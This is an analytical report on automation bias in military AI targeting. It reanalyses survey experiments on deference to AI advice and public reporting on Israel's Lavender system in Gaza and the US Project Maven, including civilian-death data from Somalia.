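Political scientists have tested machine advice against human advice on a much larger scale. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from Australia, China, Japan, South Korea, Russia, Sweden, France, Britain and the United States. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they represented only adults in cities.

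The respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or to an adversary's by comparing features such as the shape of its tail and wing tips with a guide. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each answer whether they were right. They then completed ten rounds, each with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and a partly obscured image. After their first answer, most respondents received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their mind. The researchers described the adviser either as having undergone "extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained, and they randomised whether the advice was right. Respondents in one of the nine conditions received no advice.

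Respondents changed their answer in 23% of rounds with advice. This is the study's main measure, but it is a poor measure of automation bias. It includes people who corrected a mistake because the advice was good, and it counts rounds in which the advice confirmed the respondent's initial answer.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people's reliance on AI to rise and then fall as they learned more about it. They predicted that people who know nothing about AI would be wary of it, those who know a little would be overconfident, and those who know a lot would rely on it about as much as they should. To measure this knowledge, Horowitz and Kahn built an index from quiz questions, experience with programming and AI applications, and how much people had heard about AI. The estimated chance that people would change their answer on an AI's advice was 20% at the bottom of the index, rose to a peak of 25%,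 and fell to 16% at the top.

The curve has the shape the researchers predicted, but its meaning is less clear. They describe the least knowledgeable people as averse to algorithms, but the most knowledgeable switched even less, so by that standard the experts were more averse. The switching rate alone cannot show that 16% is the right amount. There are also few people at the high-knowledge end of the curve, since three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 on an index that ran to 0.86.

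The appendix has better evidence. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that turned a wrong answer into a right one rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. One would expect an even split from people who could not tell good advice from bad. So, at least in this group, the respondents who knew more about AI seem to have been better at choosing when to follow the advice.

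Respondents got an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, when guessing would have given 2.5. It makes sense for people that close to chance to follow any adviser that is much more accurate than guessing. Consistent with the formula, those who did worst in practice switched most, changing their answer on more than 25% of an AI's suggestions, compared with 18% for people who got all five right. Many of the respondents who refused to switch may have been too stubborn, given what they had read in the survey about a thoroughly tested adviser.

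People switched their answers more often for a human adviser than for an AI when the survey described the adviser as thoroughly tested, but more often for an AI when the adviser was still in training. The researchers suggest that people see even an unfinished algorithm as safer than an inexperienced human analyst.

### The same test at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They emailed 529 students in a compulsory international relations course and offered a tiny amount of course credit, and 236 finished the survey. For comparison, the researchers used the 702 respondents from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. These respondents came from all nine countries.

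The researchers set out two opposite predictions. Cadets might follow bad advice less because West Point teaches them about AI and they expect to use it in combat. Or they might follow it more if the pressures of battle make people in the military more inclined to trust a faulty system (Defense One, 2026).

The results favoured the first prediction, but the paper contains several percentages that look as though they contradict each other:

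| Measure | Civilians | Cadets | Rounds counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% | Five practice rounds |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% | Apparently all easier rounds with AI advice |
| Followed wrong AI advice, estimated from a regression | 18.2% | 8.3% | Only easier rounds with wrong AI advice |
| Did not take correct AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% | Apparently all easier rounds with AI advice |
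| Changed answer, in the summary statistics | 23% | 14% | All rounds with advice |
| Changed answer, in the comparison of conditions | 11.6% | 6.5% | Not explained |

The two sets of figures for following wrong advice use different totals. The 9.0% for civilians and 3.9% for cadets seem to be shares of all easier rounds with AI advice, including the roughly half in which the advice was right and nobody could have made this mistake. The 18.2% and 8.3% exclude those rounds, so they are about twice as high. In both sets, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians. The cadets' figure represents only 20 mistakes, and the researchers' 95% confidence interval for the 8.3% runs from 4.4% to 12.1%.

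The two sets of rates for changing an answer are harder to explain. The lower figures are again about half the higher ones, so the researchers may have counted only some of the changes, but they don't say so. Cadets changed their answers less often than civilians in both sets.

The 45% for correct advice also needs careful interpretation. Kahn and colleagues treat it as a sign of algorithm aversion, and conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject good advice than to follow bad advice. They write that they looked for rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But their totals, 1,592 rounds for civilians and 516 for cadets, are close to the totals expected if they had included every easier round with AI advice. For example, 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and four-ninths of those rounds, or about 524, should have had AI advice.

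If so, about 258 of the cadets' rounds had correct advice, and in 229 of those the cadet didn't switch. In most of those 229 rounds, the cadet had probably already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. The figure would then be very little evidence of aversion. The researchers acknowledge part of this problem when they write that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own first answer. This study can't show which mistake is more common until somebody counts only the rounds in which the advice was correct and the cadet's first answer was wrong.

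Even the civilians followed wrong advice far less often than Holbrook's participants, who changed most of their disputed answers. Some of that gap comes from how the researchers counted. Wrong advice can mislead a person only if her first answer was right, and that was true of perhaps half the civilians. Among those, about 35% may have followed the advice, compared with about 53% in Holbrook's laboratory. The remaining difference makes sense, because the aircraft and the guide gave people something to check.

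### Training or skill

Kahn and colleagues think that military education and experience with AI probably explain the cadets' better results, though they say they can't prove it. Their case is reasonable, since the cadets knew much more about AI and were more wary of it. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while civilians clearly leaned the other way. The gap in following wrong advice also remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes towards it.

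The simplest rival explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% right in practice, compared with 52% for the civilians. If both groups thought the AI was right 70% of the time, then after a disagreement with it, a civilian's first answer would have had a 32% chance of being right, and a cadet's 59%. Switching to the AI's answer would therefore make sense for the civilian but not for the cadet, even if neither had taken a course on AI.

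Because cadets were more often right at first, they also had more correct answers that wrong advice could change. If their first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as in practice, wrong advice misled them in about 11% of the cases where it could have, compared with 35% for the civilians. By this measure, the gap between the groups is wider than in the paper's own figures.

The regression doesn't show which explanation is right. Practice scores had no significant effect on who followed wrong advice, which counts against skill as the explanation, but five rounds are a crude measure of ability. A background in AI had no significant effect either, which counts against the idea that learning about AI made the difference. With 870 rounds in the analysis, the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect of either kind.

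The civilians and cadets also took the survey three years apart. The civilians took it in 2022, before chatbots such as ChatGPT were in wide use, and the cadets in 2025, when many people had seen an AI give a confident wrong answer. The researchers argue that the comparison is still fair, because the aircraft task is the same and the average person's knowledge of AI has probably not changed much. The task is the same, but people's trust in the adviser may have changed. A new survey of civilians in 2025 would have answered this objection.

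The cadets and civilians also differed in other ways. West Point selects its students, and most of the cadets who took part were men. The civilians came from nine countries, and more of them were women. Training could explain the whole difference in results, but comparing cadets at the start and end of their education would be a much better test of this than comparing cadets with civilians.

In the study's matched samples, civilians changed their answer 12.1% of the time on an AI's advice and 11.1% on a human's. For cadets, the rates were 6.5% and 6.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the study doesn't clearly show that people are more easily swayed by machines than by other people. Following a machine's wrong advice is still automation bias, but if targeting staff follow human analysts about as readily, replacing the software with an analyst who makes the same mistakes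 wouldn't help.

Cadets responded to the survey's description of the adviser's training. They changed their answer 8.5% of the time when it said the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6% when it said the adviser was still being tested. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues see this as evidence that the cadets' trust was well calibrated. The cadets' response was sensible, since testing should be a sign of quality in real life, but in the experiment the description had nothing to do with whether the advice was right.

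The study's design left no room for omission errors, in which a person misses an aircraft because the machine failed to report it. Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones, as the Patriot crews did, but they did not decide whether to fire, and the task did not involve civilians on the ground. Neither paper compares wrong "enemy" answers with wrong "friendly" ones, so neither can show whether deference would have led to more attacks.

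The researchers also warn that individual bias is only one source of danger. If a military's standard procedures call for more trust in a system than its accuracy warrants, an officer can follow bad advice without being biased herself. They want the experiment repeated with sergeants and other non-commissioned officers, with other branches, and with mid-career officers. Enlisted personnel matter especially for drones because American sensor operators are enlisted.

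### What officers say they trust

Research on more senior officers has mostly asked about their attitudes. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare officers for the military's highest ranks. Most of those surveyed were between 36 and 55. Each read nine descriptions of an AI system used in a war against an equally strong enemy, and rated their trust in the system. The descriptions combined features at random, such as the system's precision, its purpose, how much control humans kept, and how many civilians died, so Lushenko could estimate how much each feature affected trust.

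On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for systems with the highest precision and 0.59 for those with the lowest. Officers trusted AI more for collecting intelligence (0.68) or protecting forces (0.66) than for strikes. They also trusted it more when humans kept some control and when international rules governed its use. Lushenko had predicted that international rules would increase trust, partly because they might help to spread accountability for civilian deaths. The survey did not test this explanation, but if it is right, oversight could make some officers more comfortable because they would be held less accountable.

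He concludes that officers weigh a system's features carefully, and that this contradicts claims that service members defer to machines uncritically. He cites a 2025 study by Miron and colleagues, which found that senior British officers considered largely similar factors. These results show what officers think a trustworthy system looks like, but not what the same officers do when a system recommends a target. Virtually all the airline pilots in the flight simulations acted on an alert alone, although they too knew that they should not.

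An officer can also use a system without trusting it. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, argued that officers may approve AI-enhanced weapons even if they distrust them, and called this a serious problem. Commanders may order officers to use a system, or officers may believe that an enemy will gain an advantage if they refuse. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, reported that service members questioned the merits of working with AI in a war against a near-equal enemy. Evidence that officers are sceptical therefore does not show that they will reject bad recommendations.

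The survey also gave respondents the system's precision and the number of civilian deaths, information that targeting staff seldom have. An officer in an operations centre who trusts only highly precise systems has to rely on what others say about their precision. One sentence about testing made the West Point cadets change their answers nearly twice as often, although the advisers it described were no more likely to be right.

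## Lavender: machine-made target lists in Gaza

In late 2023, a program called Lavender gave Israeli intelligence officers choosing targets in Gaza the names of suspected militants. An internal check had found it right about 90% of the time. Like the West Point cadets, the officers reportedly had little more than a statement about testing to judge the program's accuracy by.

Most of the public detail comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (3 April 2024), an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham. He interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI that produced targets. All six are anonymous, and some are identified only by an initial. The Israeli military denies much of what they said.

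The officers mostly described air force bombs that brought down whole houses, not drone strikes. Three said the army used only unguided bombs, which are cheaper, on the junior militants Lavender had marked. The IDF, Israel's military, replied in a statement to the Guardian that the clear majority of its munitions were precision-guided and that trained pilots release the unguided ones at a calculated point. Both accounts could be true, since a US intelligence estimate put unguided bombs at about 45% of the total. Drones supplied some of the video, but crewed aircraft apparently dropped most of these bombs. Targets are identified in much the same way for either kind of aircraft.

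### How scores became a list

Before the war, according to the officers, the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. An officer who proposed such a target had to show that the man was senior and find out where he lived and when he was there. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people in Israel, the army decided that any member of Hamas's military wing could be bombed at home, whatever his rank. People made that decision, but they couldn't carry it out by hand. B., a senior officer, said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior members and did not know who they were.

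Lavender drew on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Its developers gave it data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and it looked for other people with similar characteristics. It then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant.

Lavender's exact inputs are secret. The commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had described a similar machine in a book. His examples of suspicious characteristics included sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. People familiar with Lavender gave The Washington Post the same examples for its December 2024 investigation, and added appearing in Hamas's files. But civilians also change phones and addresses during a war. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) reports that Human Rights Watch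 raised concerns about inferring membership from such patterns.

One source who had worked with the data team said that Lavender's training examples included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. A program that learns from such examples will give high ratings to other people who use their phones as civil defence workers do. An officer who sees only the rating cannot notice this.

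Someone also has to choose the rating above which a person becomes a potential target. B. said his superiors constantly demanded more targets, and that on days when there weren't enough, the army attacked at a lower threshold. He said the list peaked at 37,000 people, but that the number kept changing with the definition of a Hamas operative. When the definition was broad, the machine flagged police officers and civil defence staff.

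When officers lower the threshold, the names they add are wrong more often than the average error rate for the whole list suggests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people score above 90 and 10% of them are civilians. Lowering the threshold to 80 adds another 10,000 people, of whom 40% are civilians. Civilians now make up 25% of the whole list, but 40% of the added names. Someone who still thinks the program is 90% accurate will be most mistaken about these added people, whom he targets when he has few others left.

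### What the 90% figure covered

According to +972 Magazine's sources, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand about two weeks into the war. They found that Lavender had correctly identified a person's affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. The army, which until then had used Lavender only as an aid, then authorised officers to adopt its lists wholesale.

This figure applies only to the threshold the staff tested, and nobody outside the military has audited it. Affiliation with Hamas is also a looser standard than membership of its military wing, because Hamas also ran Gaza's government, including the police. Sampling error is the smallest of these problems. If the staff checked 300 names, it would be about three and a half percentage points either way.

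B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or someone else. The army would then bomb the new owner at home with his family. Checking names against intelligence files would not necessarily reveal this error, because the name could be correct even though the phone had changed hands. The rate of mistaken strikes could therefore have been higher than 10%, or lower where officers did further work. If the 10% held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake, but no public source says how many the army attacked.

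### Twenty seconds or five hours

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, dozens of times a day, checking only that the person was a man, and that he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". The army assumed that a woman on the list was probably a mistake, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. Hearing the person's voice was enough for the check. This could reveal that a man had given his phone to his wife, but would miss the error if the new user was also a man, such as his brother.

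The IDF rejects this account. In a statement, it describes Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the military may attack. It denies using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one, and says analysts must independently verify each target.

That denial is hard to reconcile with what an Israeli officer had said publicly. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's data science centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said that his staff ranked the results and set a threshold. He also insisted that people make the final decisions. The Post's sources also described a score for each person. The military may mean that a rating does not count as an identification until an analyst confirms it, but the dispute would then be mostly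 about what the analysts did.

The Post found much wider variation in vetting. Checking a recommendation from Lavender or its sister program took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. Two people said the army had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction but reduced this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any confirmation. Another person said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target be male.

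Kahn and colleagues cite the Post's investigation in a footnote to their West Point study and call the reports of checks lasting seconds "likely incorrect". The three-minute minimum does contradict the idea that every check took 20 seconds, but their conclusion goes too far, because the Post's own sources also described checks as cursory as B.'s. The accounts are consistent if checks varied by unit, by week and by the rank of the target. One of +972 Magazine's sources defended varying them by rank, arguing that only senior commanders were worth an analyst's time.

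The footnote's point about commanders is more persuasive. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If so, an officer who spent 20 seconds on a target was following a rule about how much error to tolerate, and his behaviour is weak evidence of how far he personally trusted the machine.

### The number of bystanders allowed

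The officers said that commanders also set how many civilians an attack could kill. One said the limit for each junior militant was 20 during the first weeks of the war, and another said it was 15. B. said the limit was 15 in the first week, then fell to five, which ruled out many attacks when a whole family was at home, and later rose again. The officers said the army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths in attacks on some senior militant commanders.

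These limits were far above earlier practice. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, told the Post that in 2014 the accepted ratio was one civilian for a high-level militant. Gen. Peter Gersten said the usual figure for a low-level commander in the American campaign against Islamic State was zero civilians.

The New York Times reached a similar conclusion from a larger group of more than 100 soldiers and officials. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) traces the looser rules to an order at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, which let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 people in each airstrike. Airwars, a conflict monitor, states in *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* that it gave the newspaper data on 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. According to Country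 News, the military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the attack but said its forces had followed the law.

Abraham and Rachel Szor returned to the subject in *NAZA*, a documentary that opened in Venice in September 2026. Its title is the Hebrew abbreviation for collateral damage. The film features 24 anonymous Israeli insiders, one of whom called 20 deaths the "benchmark" for a junior Hamas member. *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026) summarises the military's response. The military accepts that commanders used numerical thresholds. It says these determined how senior the approving officer had to be, and that the officer still had to judge whether the expected harm was excessive, as the rule of proportionality requires.

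Both sides agree that the numbers existed. An officer quoted in the 2024 investigation said that a strike with 20 expected deaths needed no special permission, which would also be true if the numbers only determined how senior the approving officer had to be. The two sides disagree over whether the mid-ranking officer then weighed each case or treated anything under 20 as approved. Under pressure to attack more, officers could easily start treating a limit meant to determine who decides on a strike as approval for the strike itself.

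*NAZA* adds less independent evidence than its 24 witnesses suggest, because it builds on Abraham's earlier reporting and the witnesses describe different things, from phone surveillance to the burning of houses. The Times of Israel's *NAZA's claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* points out that the film's most extreme figure, an approval to risk 500 civilian deaths for one target, comes from a single interviewee. The military denies ever planning or approving such a strike. The Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* objects that intelligence officers produce early estimates and may not see the final decision. The Guardian, which produced the film, answered that some of the witnesses had worked on final authorisations. This dispute doesn't affect the limit of 15 to 20, because the New York Times had reported much the same number.

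### Two causes of civilian death

A civilian can die in such a strike because the army took him for a militant, or because he was near someone it was willing to kill. A simple calculation separates the two. Suppose that an army carries out 1,000 strikes, each aimed at one person. In each there is a 0.1 chance that this person is a civilian wrongly identified as a militant, and the strike always kills him. It also kills an average of 0.5 bystanders, all of them civilians, whether or not the identification was right. The expected number of civilian deaths is

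1,000 × (0.1 + 0.5) = 600.

These numbers are hypothetical, and only the 0.1 resembles a figure anyone has reported for Lavender. Changing one assumption at a time gives different totals:

| Change | Strikes | Wrongly identified people killed | Bystanders killed | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 500 | 600 |
| Half as many misidentifications | 1,000 | 50 | 500 | 550 |
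| Half as many bystander deaths | 1,000 | 100 | 250 | 350 |
| Analysts catch half of the misidentifications, and the army cancels those strikes | 950 | 50 | 475 | 525 |
| Twice as many strikes | 2,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

The second row assumes that the army attacks a real militant in place of each civilian it no longer misidentifies, so just as many bystanders die. If it cancels those strikes instead, as in the fourth row, the civilians' families survive too. Even then, better identification saves far fewer people than halving bystander deaths.

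This result depends on bystanders outnumbering misidentified people. When small missiles hit men alone on empty roads, the average number of bystanders killed may be close to zero, in which case misidentification causes nearly all the civilian deaths. When bombs destroy family homes, far more bystanders than misidentified people die. If such strikes killed an average of only two bystanders, far below the reported limits, they would still kill 20 bystanders for every misidentified person. The reported limits are not averages, however, and no public data show how many people died in the strikes that began with Lavender.

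The overall share of civilians among the dead can't fill this gap. Al Jazeera Mubasher (2025) reported that the Guardian's analysis of Israeli military data put that share at 83%. If misidentification were the only cause of civilian deaths, the reported 10% error rate would make civilians 10% of the dead, far below 83%. But the total also includes people killed by ground troops and in strikes that did not involve Lavender.

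### Deference to the machine or orders from commanders

Judging by the officers' accounts, limits set by people probably explain much more of the alleged excess than misplaced trust in Lavender does. The timing supports this, because the order that allowed up to 20 deaths came on the first day of the war, about two weeks before the army reportedly let officers adopt Lavender's lists without further checks. One officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two, though others remembered it going on for longer. If E. is right, much of it happened while the program was still only an aid.

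It is also unclear how much of the misidentification came from automation bias. The officers said their superiors had told them to treat Lavender's output as an order. They knew about the 10% error rate, and one of them said the army handled mistakes "statistically". An army that knowingly accepts one wrong name in ten is making a choice about civilians' lives, and officers with a more accurate sense of Lavender's reliability would not have changed that choice. If there was a bias, it may have been among commanders, who relied on one test even though the threshold kept changing.

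Some of the testimony sounds like deference to the machine. B. said that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that the machine's coldness "made it easier". His concern about grieving soldiers was reasonable, but his comparison leaves out the alternative that the military says it required, in which an analyst examines the evidence behind the machine's suggestion. The ease he described resembles the cadets' lower responsibility ratings in the Belgian drone simulations, but his recollection alone can't show that this feeling changed what he did.

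Senior commanders may have had no chance to trust the machine too much or too little. A former senior official told the Post that the reports they received didn't separate algorithms' findings from those of human sources. An internal audit had found that one language program was less accurate than a human officer, but a commander who doubted such programs couldn't tell from the reports which targets to question.

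The calculation also separates the two causes too neatly, because software helped to estimate the number of bystanders. A soldier told the Post about a bombing campaign against some 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts counted the phones connected to a nearby tower, estimated from this how many people were there, and divided that number by the district's usual population. If the result was 25% or less, the program showed a green light and the buildings could go to a commander for a decision. The count missed children without phones and anyone whose phone was switched off. An average of 25% can also mean either that every building is a quarter full or that one in four is full and the rest are empty. If bystanders died because of such an estimate, trust in a machine contributed to their deaths.

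Speed makes it even harder to divide the deaths between the two causes, since doubling the number of strikes doubles the deaths from both. Habsora, or "the Gospel", Lavender's sister program, mainly recommends buildings and other sites as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and the machine, once activated, produced 100 a day.

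In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that this was AI's main contribution. He cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. When told that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000, and the chief of staff answered that the army did not have that many approved targets. By 10 November, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014.

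He is persuasive about the number of approved targets. The allowance of 20 deaths for a junior militant could do much less harm when the army didn't know who the junior militants were. His claim that killing on this scale would have been impossible without AI is harder to accept. By the same account, Netanyahu said he did not care about targets and told the army to bring down buildings, and a government willing to give that order might have bombed without a list. One of +972 Magazine's sources thought the strikes on low-ranking men were more ethical than those that toppled evacuated high-rises just to cause destruction. The military told the Post that its tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage, but nobody can test that claim unless the military releases records of each strike.

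### One killing in several parts

Suppose, still following the officers' accounts, that a civil defence worker in Gaza lives with his wife, his mother and four children. A data scientist has labelled civil defence workers as Hamas operatives in Lavender's training data, so Lavender rates him at 78. The threshold was 80 yesterday, but someone lowers it to 75 today because there are too few targets. An officer hears a male voice on the worker's phone and approves him as a target. Another officer adds him to "Where's Daddy?", a program that alerts the army when a marked man comes home. When he comes home at eleven at night, six other people are in the house. The army's limit is 15 civilian deaths, and an unguided bomb is the cheapest weapon that can destroy the house.

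Nobody in this sequence decided that a rescue worker and his family should die. The data scientist wrote a definition, the person who lowered the threshold was filling a quota, and whoever set the limit of 15 had never heard of the man. The officer who listened to his voice was checking whether he was male. The last officer could see that the expected deaths were within the limit, but that limit was for killing a militant, and he had no reason to doubt that one was in the house.

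This is also the problem of many hands, but unlike in Uruzgan, where people failed to pass on contrary information, the family would still die even if everyone did exactly what the procedure required. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, makes a similar point about AI-supported targeting in general. She describes control as spread among programmers, data labellers and users, and argues that human and machine errors are increasingly hard to separate.

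Low-ranking people reportedly made some of the largest decisions. One source said that he had added about 1,200 names to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. It made sense to him at the time, and he only later saw it as a serious decision. He may not have thought of it as deciding to kill anyone, since other people would approve each strike. But if half of those strikes had gone ahead and each had killed two bystanders, his additions would have led to 1,200 bystander deaths.

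Even though the work was divided, a commander who knew the length of the list, the error rate and the limit on bystander deaths could have estimated how many people would die before the bombing began. D., another intelligence officer, said that once every target with a link to Hamas was legitimate and the army approved almost any collateral damage, it was clear that thousands of people would die.

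## Project Maven: from drone video in Somalia to the Minab school strike

The United States has had its own AI targeting programme, Project Maven, since 2017. Maven began by picking out objects in drone video, a simpler job than Lavender's, which was to rate how likely people were to be militants. American staff now use it to prepare whole air campaigns. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes Maven contributed to, so the public evidence on civilian deaths is thin. It consists mostly of a before-and-after count from Somalia, an attack on one vehicle in Syria, and leaks from an unpublished investigation into a missile strike on an Iranian school.

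### From finding objects to planning strikes

Drones and satellites were producing more images than analysts could look at. To reduce the backlog, the Pentagon and several contractors trained algorithms on large collections of images and video. In this method, called computer vision, people label the trucks and figures in many thousands of frames, and the program adjusts itself until its labels mostly match theirs. It can then mark similar shapes in new video. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after protests over its involvement, and the data company Palantir took its place, as Shabibi (2026) recounts in *Maven's dawn*.

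Computer vision works less well where the scenery differs from the training images. The journalist Katrina Manson, author of the 2026 book *Project Maven*, wrote that the first models' detection accuracy was below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. Military Times cites later Pentagon figures, published in 2024, that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%.

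If Maven's 60% and the analysts' 84% applied to a yes-or-no question, and their errors were independent, an analyst who disagreed with Maven would be right about 78% of the time. It would then make sense to treat Maven's label as a reason to look at something rather than as an answer. Newer versions may be better. A program's confidence score doesn't necessarily show whether its answer is right. In 2021 an experimental Air Force targeting program was right about 25% of the time but gave its answers a confidence of 90%. General Daniel Simpson, who described the test, called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

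Object detection is now only one part of Maven. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines more than 150 data inputs in one program, where staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that this cuts hours or days of work to minutes. The system can also suggest targets and help staff compare ways of hitting them, including how much fuel an aircraft needs and which bomb to use.

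It also includes Claude, Anthropic's language model. According to Albergotti, Claude scans and summarises documents. Military Times describes a larger role, in which Claude ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. The difference matters because a lawyer in a hurry can sign a finished draft without doing the legal reasoning that a summary would still require.

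Mistakes are also harder to find in the newer system. When a program labels a pipe as a rocket launcher in a video, the analyst can still see the pipe on the screen. But a recommended target may depend on a satellite image, an intercepted call and an old database entry, and any of them could be wrong.

American officials first spoke publicly about Maven's part in particular strikes in February 2024, just after the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command (Centcom), said Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. Airwars reported that the strikes killed a student. The military later called it "more likely than not" that two civilians had died, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. Moore was describing the operation in general, so her statement doesn't establish that the software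 was at fault in these deaths.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office manages Project Maven, according to Just Security. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a "program of record", an established part of the military's plans, and pushed every branch to adopt it by September.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven arrived in Somalia in December 2017, at Baledogle airbase, where American special forces were stationed. The United States had carried out raids and drone strikes there for over a decade, mainly against al-Shabaab, an Islamist insurgent group. Maven's developers had trained their first models on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than higher-profile wars such as Iraq and Afghanistan. Manson adds that "the operational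 risks of messing up weren't as high", though this can only have been true for the Americans.

In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published a joint analysis of the two years before and after Maven's arrival, which appeared in The Intercept as Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). The counts in the following table come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026). The rates and ratios were calculated from those counts for this report.

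| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 times |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths comes from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 are due to the extra strikes and about 19 to the higher toll per strike.

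The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is less certain than the rise in the number of strikes. The share rose from one in seven of 64 strikes, or about nine, to one in five of 153, or about 31. If the true share had stayed the same, a gap this large would still appear by chance roughly one time in four. The increase in the number of strikes is much too large to be explained by chance.

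The bigger difficulty is that other things changed besides Maven. Earlier in 2017, President Donald Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike there required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened that standard, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and relied more on private contractors.

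Looser rules could produce everything in the table without software. If officers no longer need to be nearly certain that civilians are safe, they will approve more strikes, and a larger share of those strikes will hit civilians. The Intercept (2019) made this connection before Maven's presence in Somalia was publicly known. It reported that attacks had at least tripled under Trump, and described an Amnesty International investigation of five strikes that killed 14 people. Africa Command, the US headquarters responsible for operations in Somalia, rejected Amnesty's findings.

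Maven may still have contributed. It was meant to find more targets and speed up targeting, and 2.4 times as many strikes is what one would expect if it succeeded. In that case, it would have contributed to deaths even if nobody deferred to it, just as doubling the number of strikes doubled both kinds of civilian death in the calculation for Gaza. But the looser rules and the software arrived within months of each other, and the "before" period already includes some months under the looser rules. To separate their effects, researchers would need to know which strikes used Maven and compare them with others under the same rules.

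Shabibi also writes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is correct, but the data could not have shown such an effect. If better detection had saved some civilians while looser rules killed many more, total civilian deaths would still have risen. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology was "critical" to protecting civilians in war, and the Somalia figures neither support nor refute that.

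The monitoring may also have changed partway through the second period, because the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of Airwars' information on strikes before 2019. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths since 2007 from actions that the United States declared or probably carried out. The analysis counts 104 in only four years, so it presumably includes some strikes with weaker evidence of American involvement.

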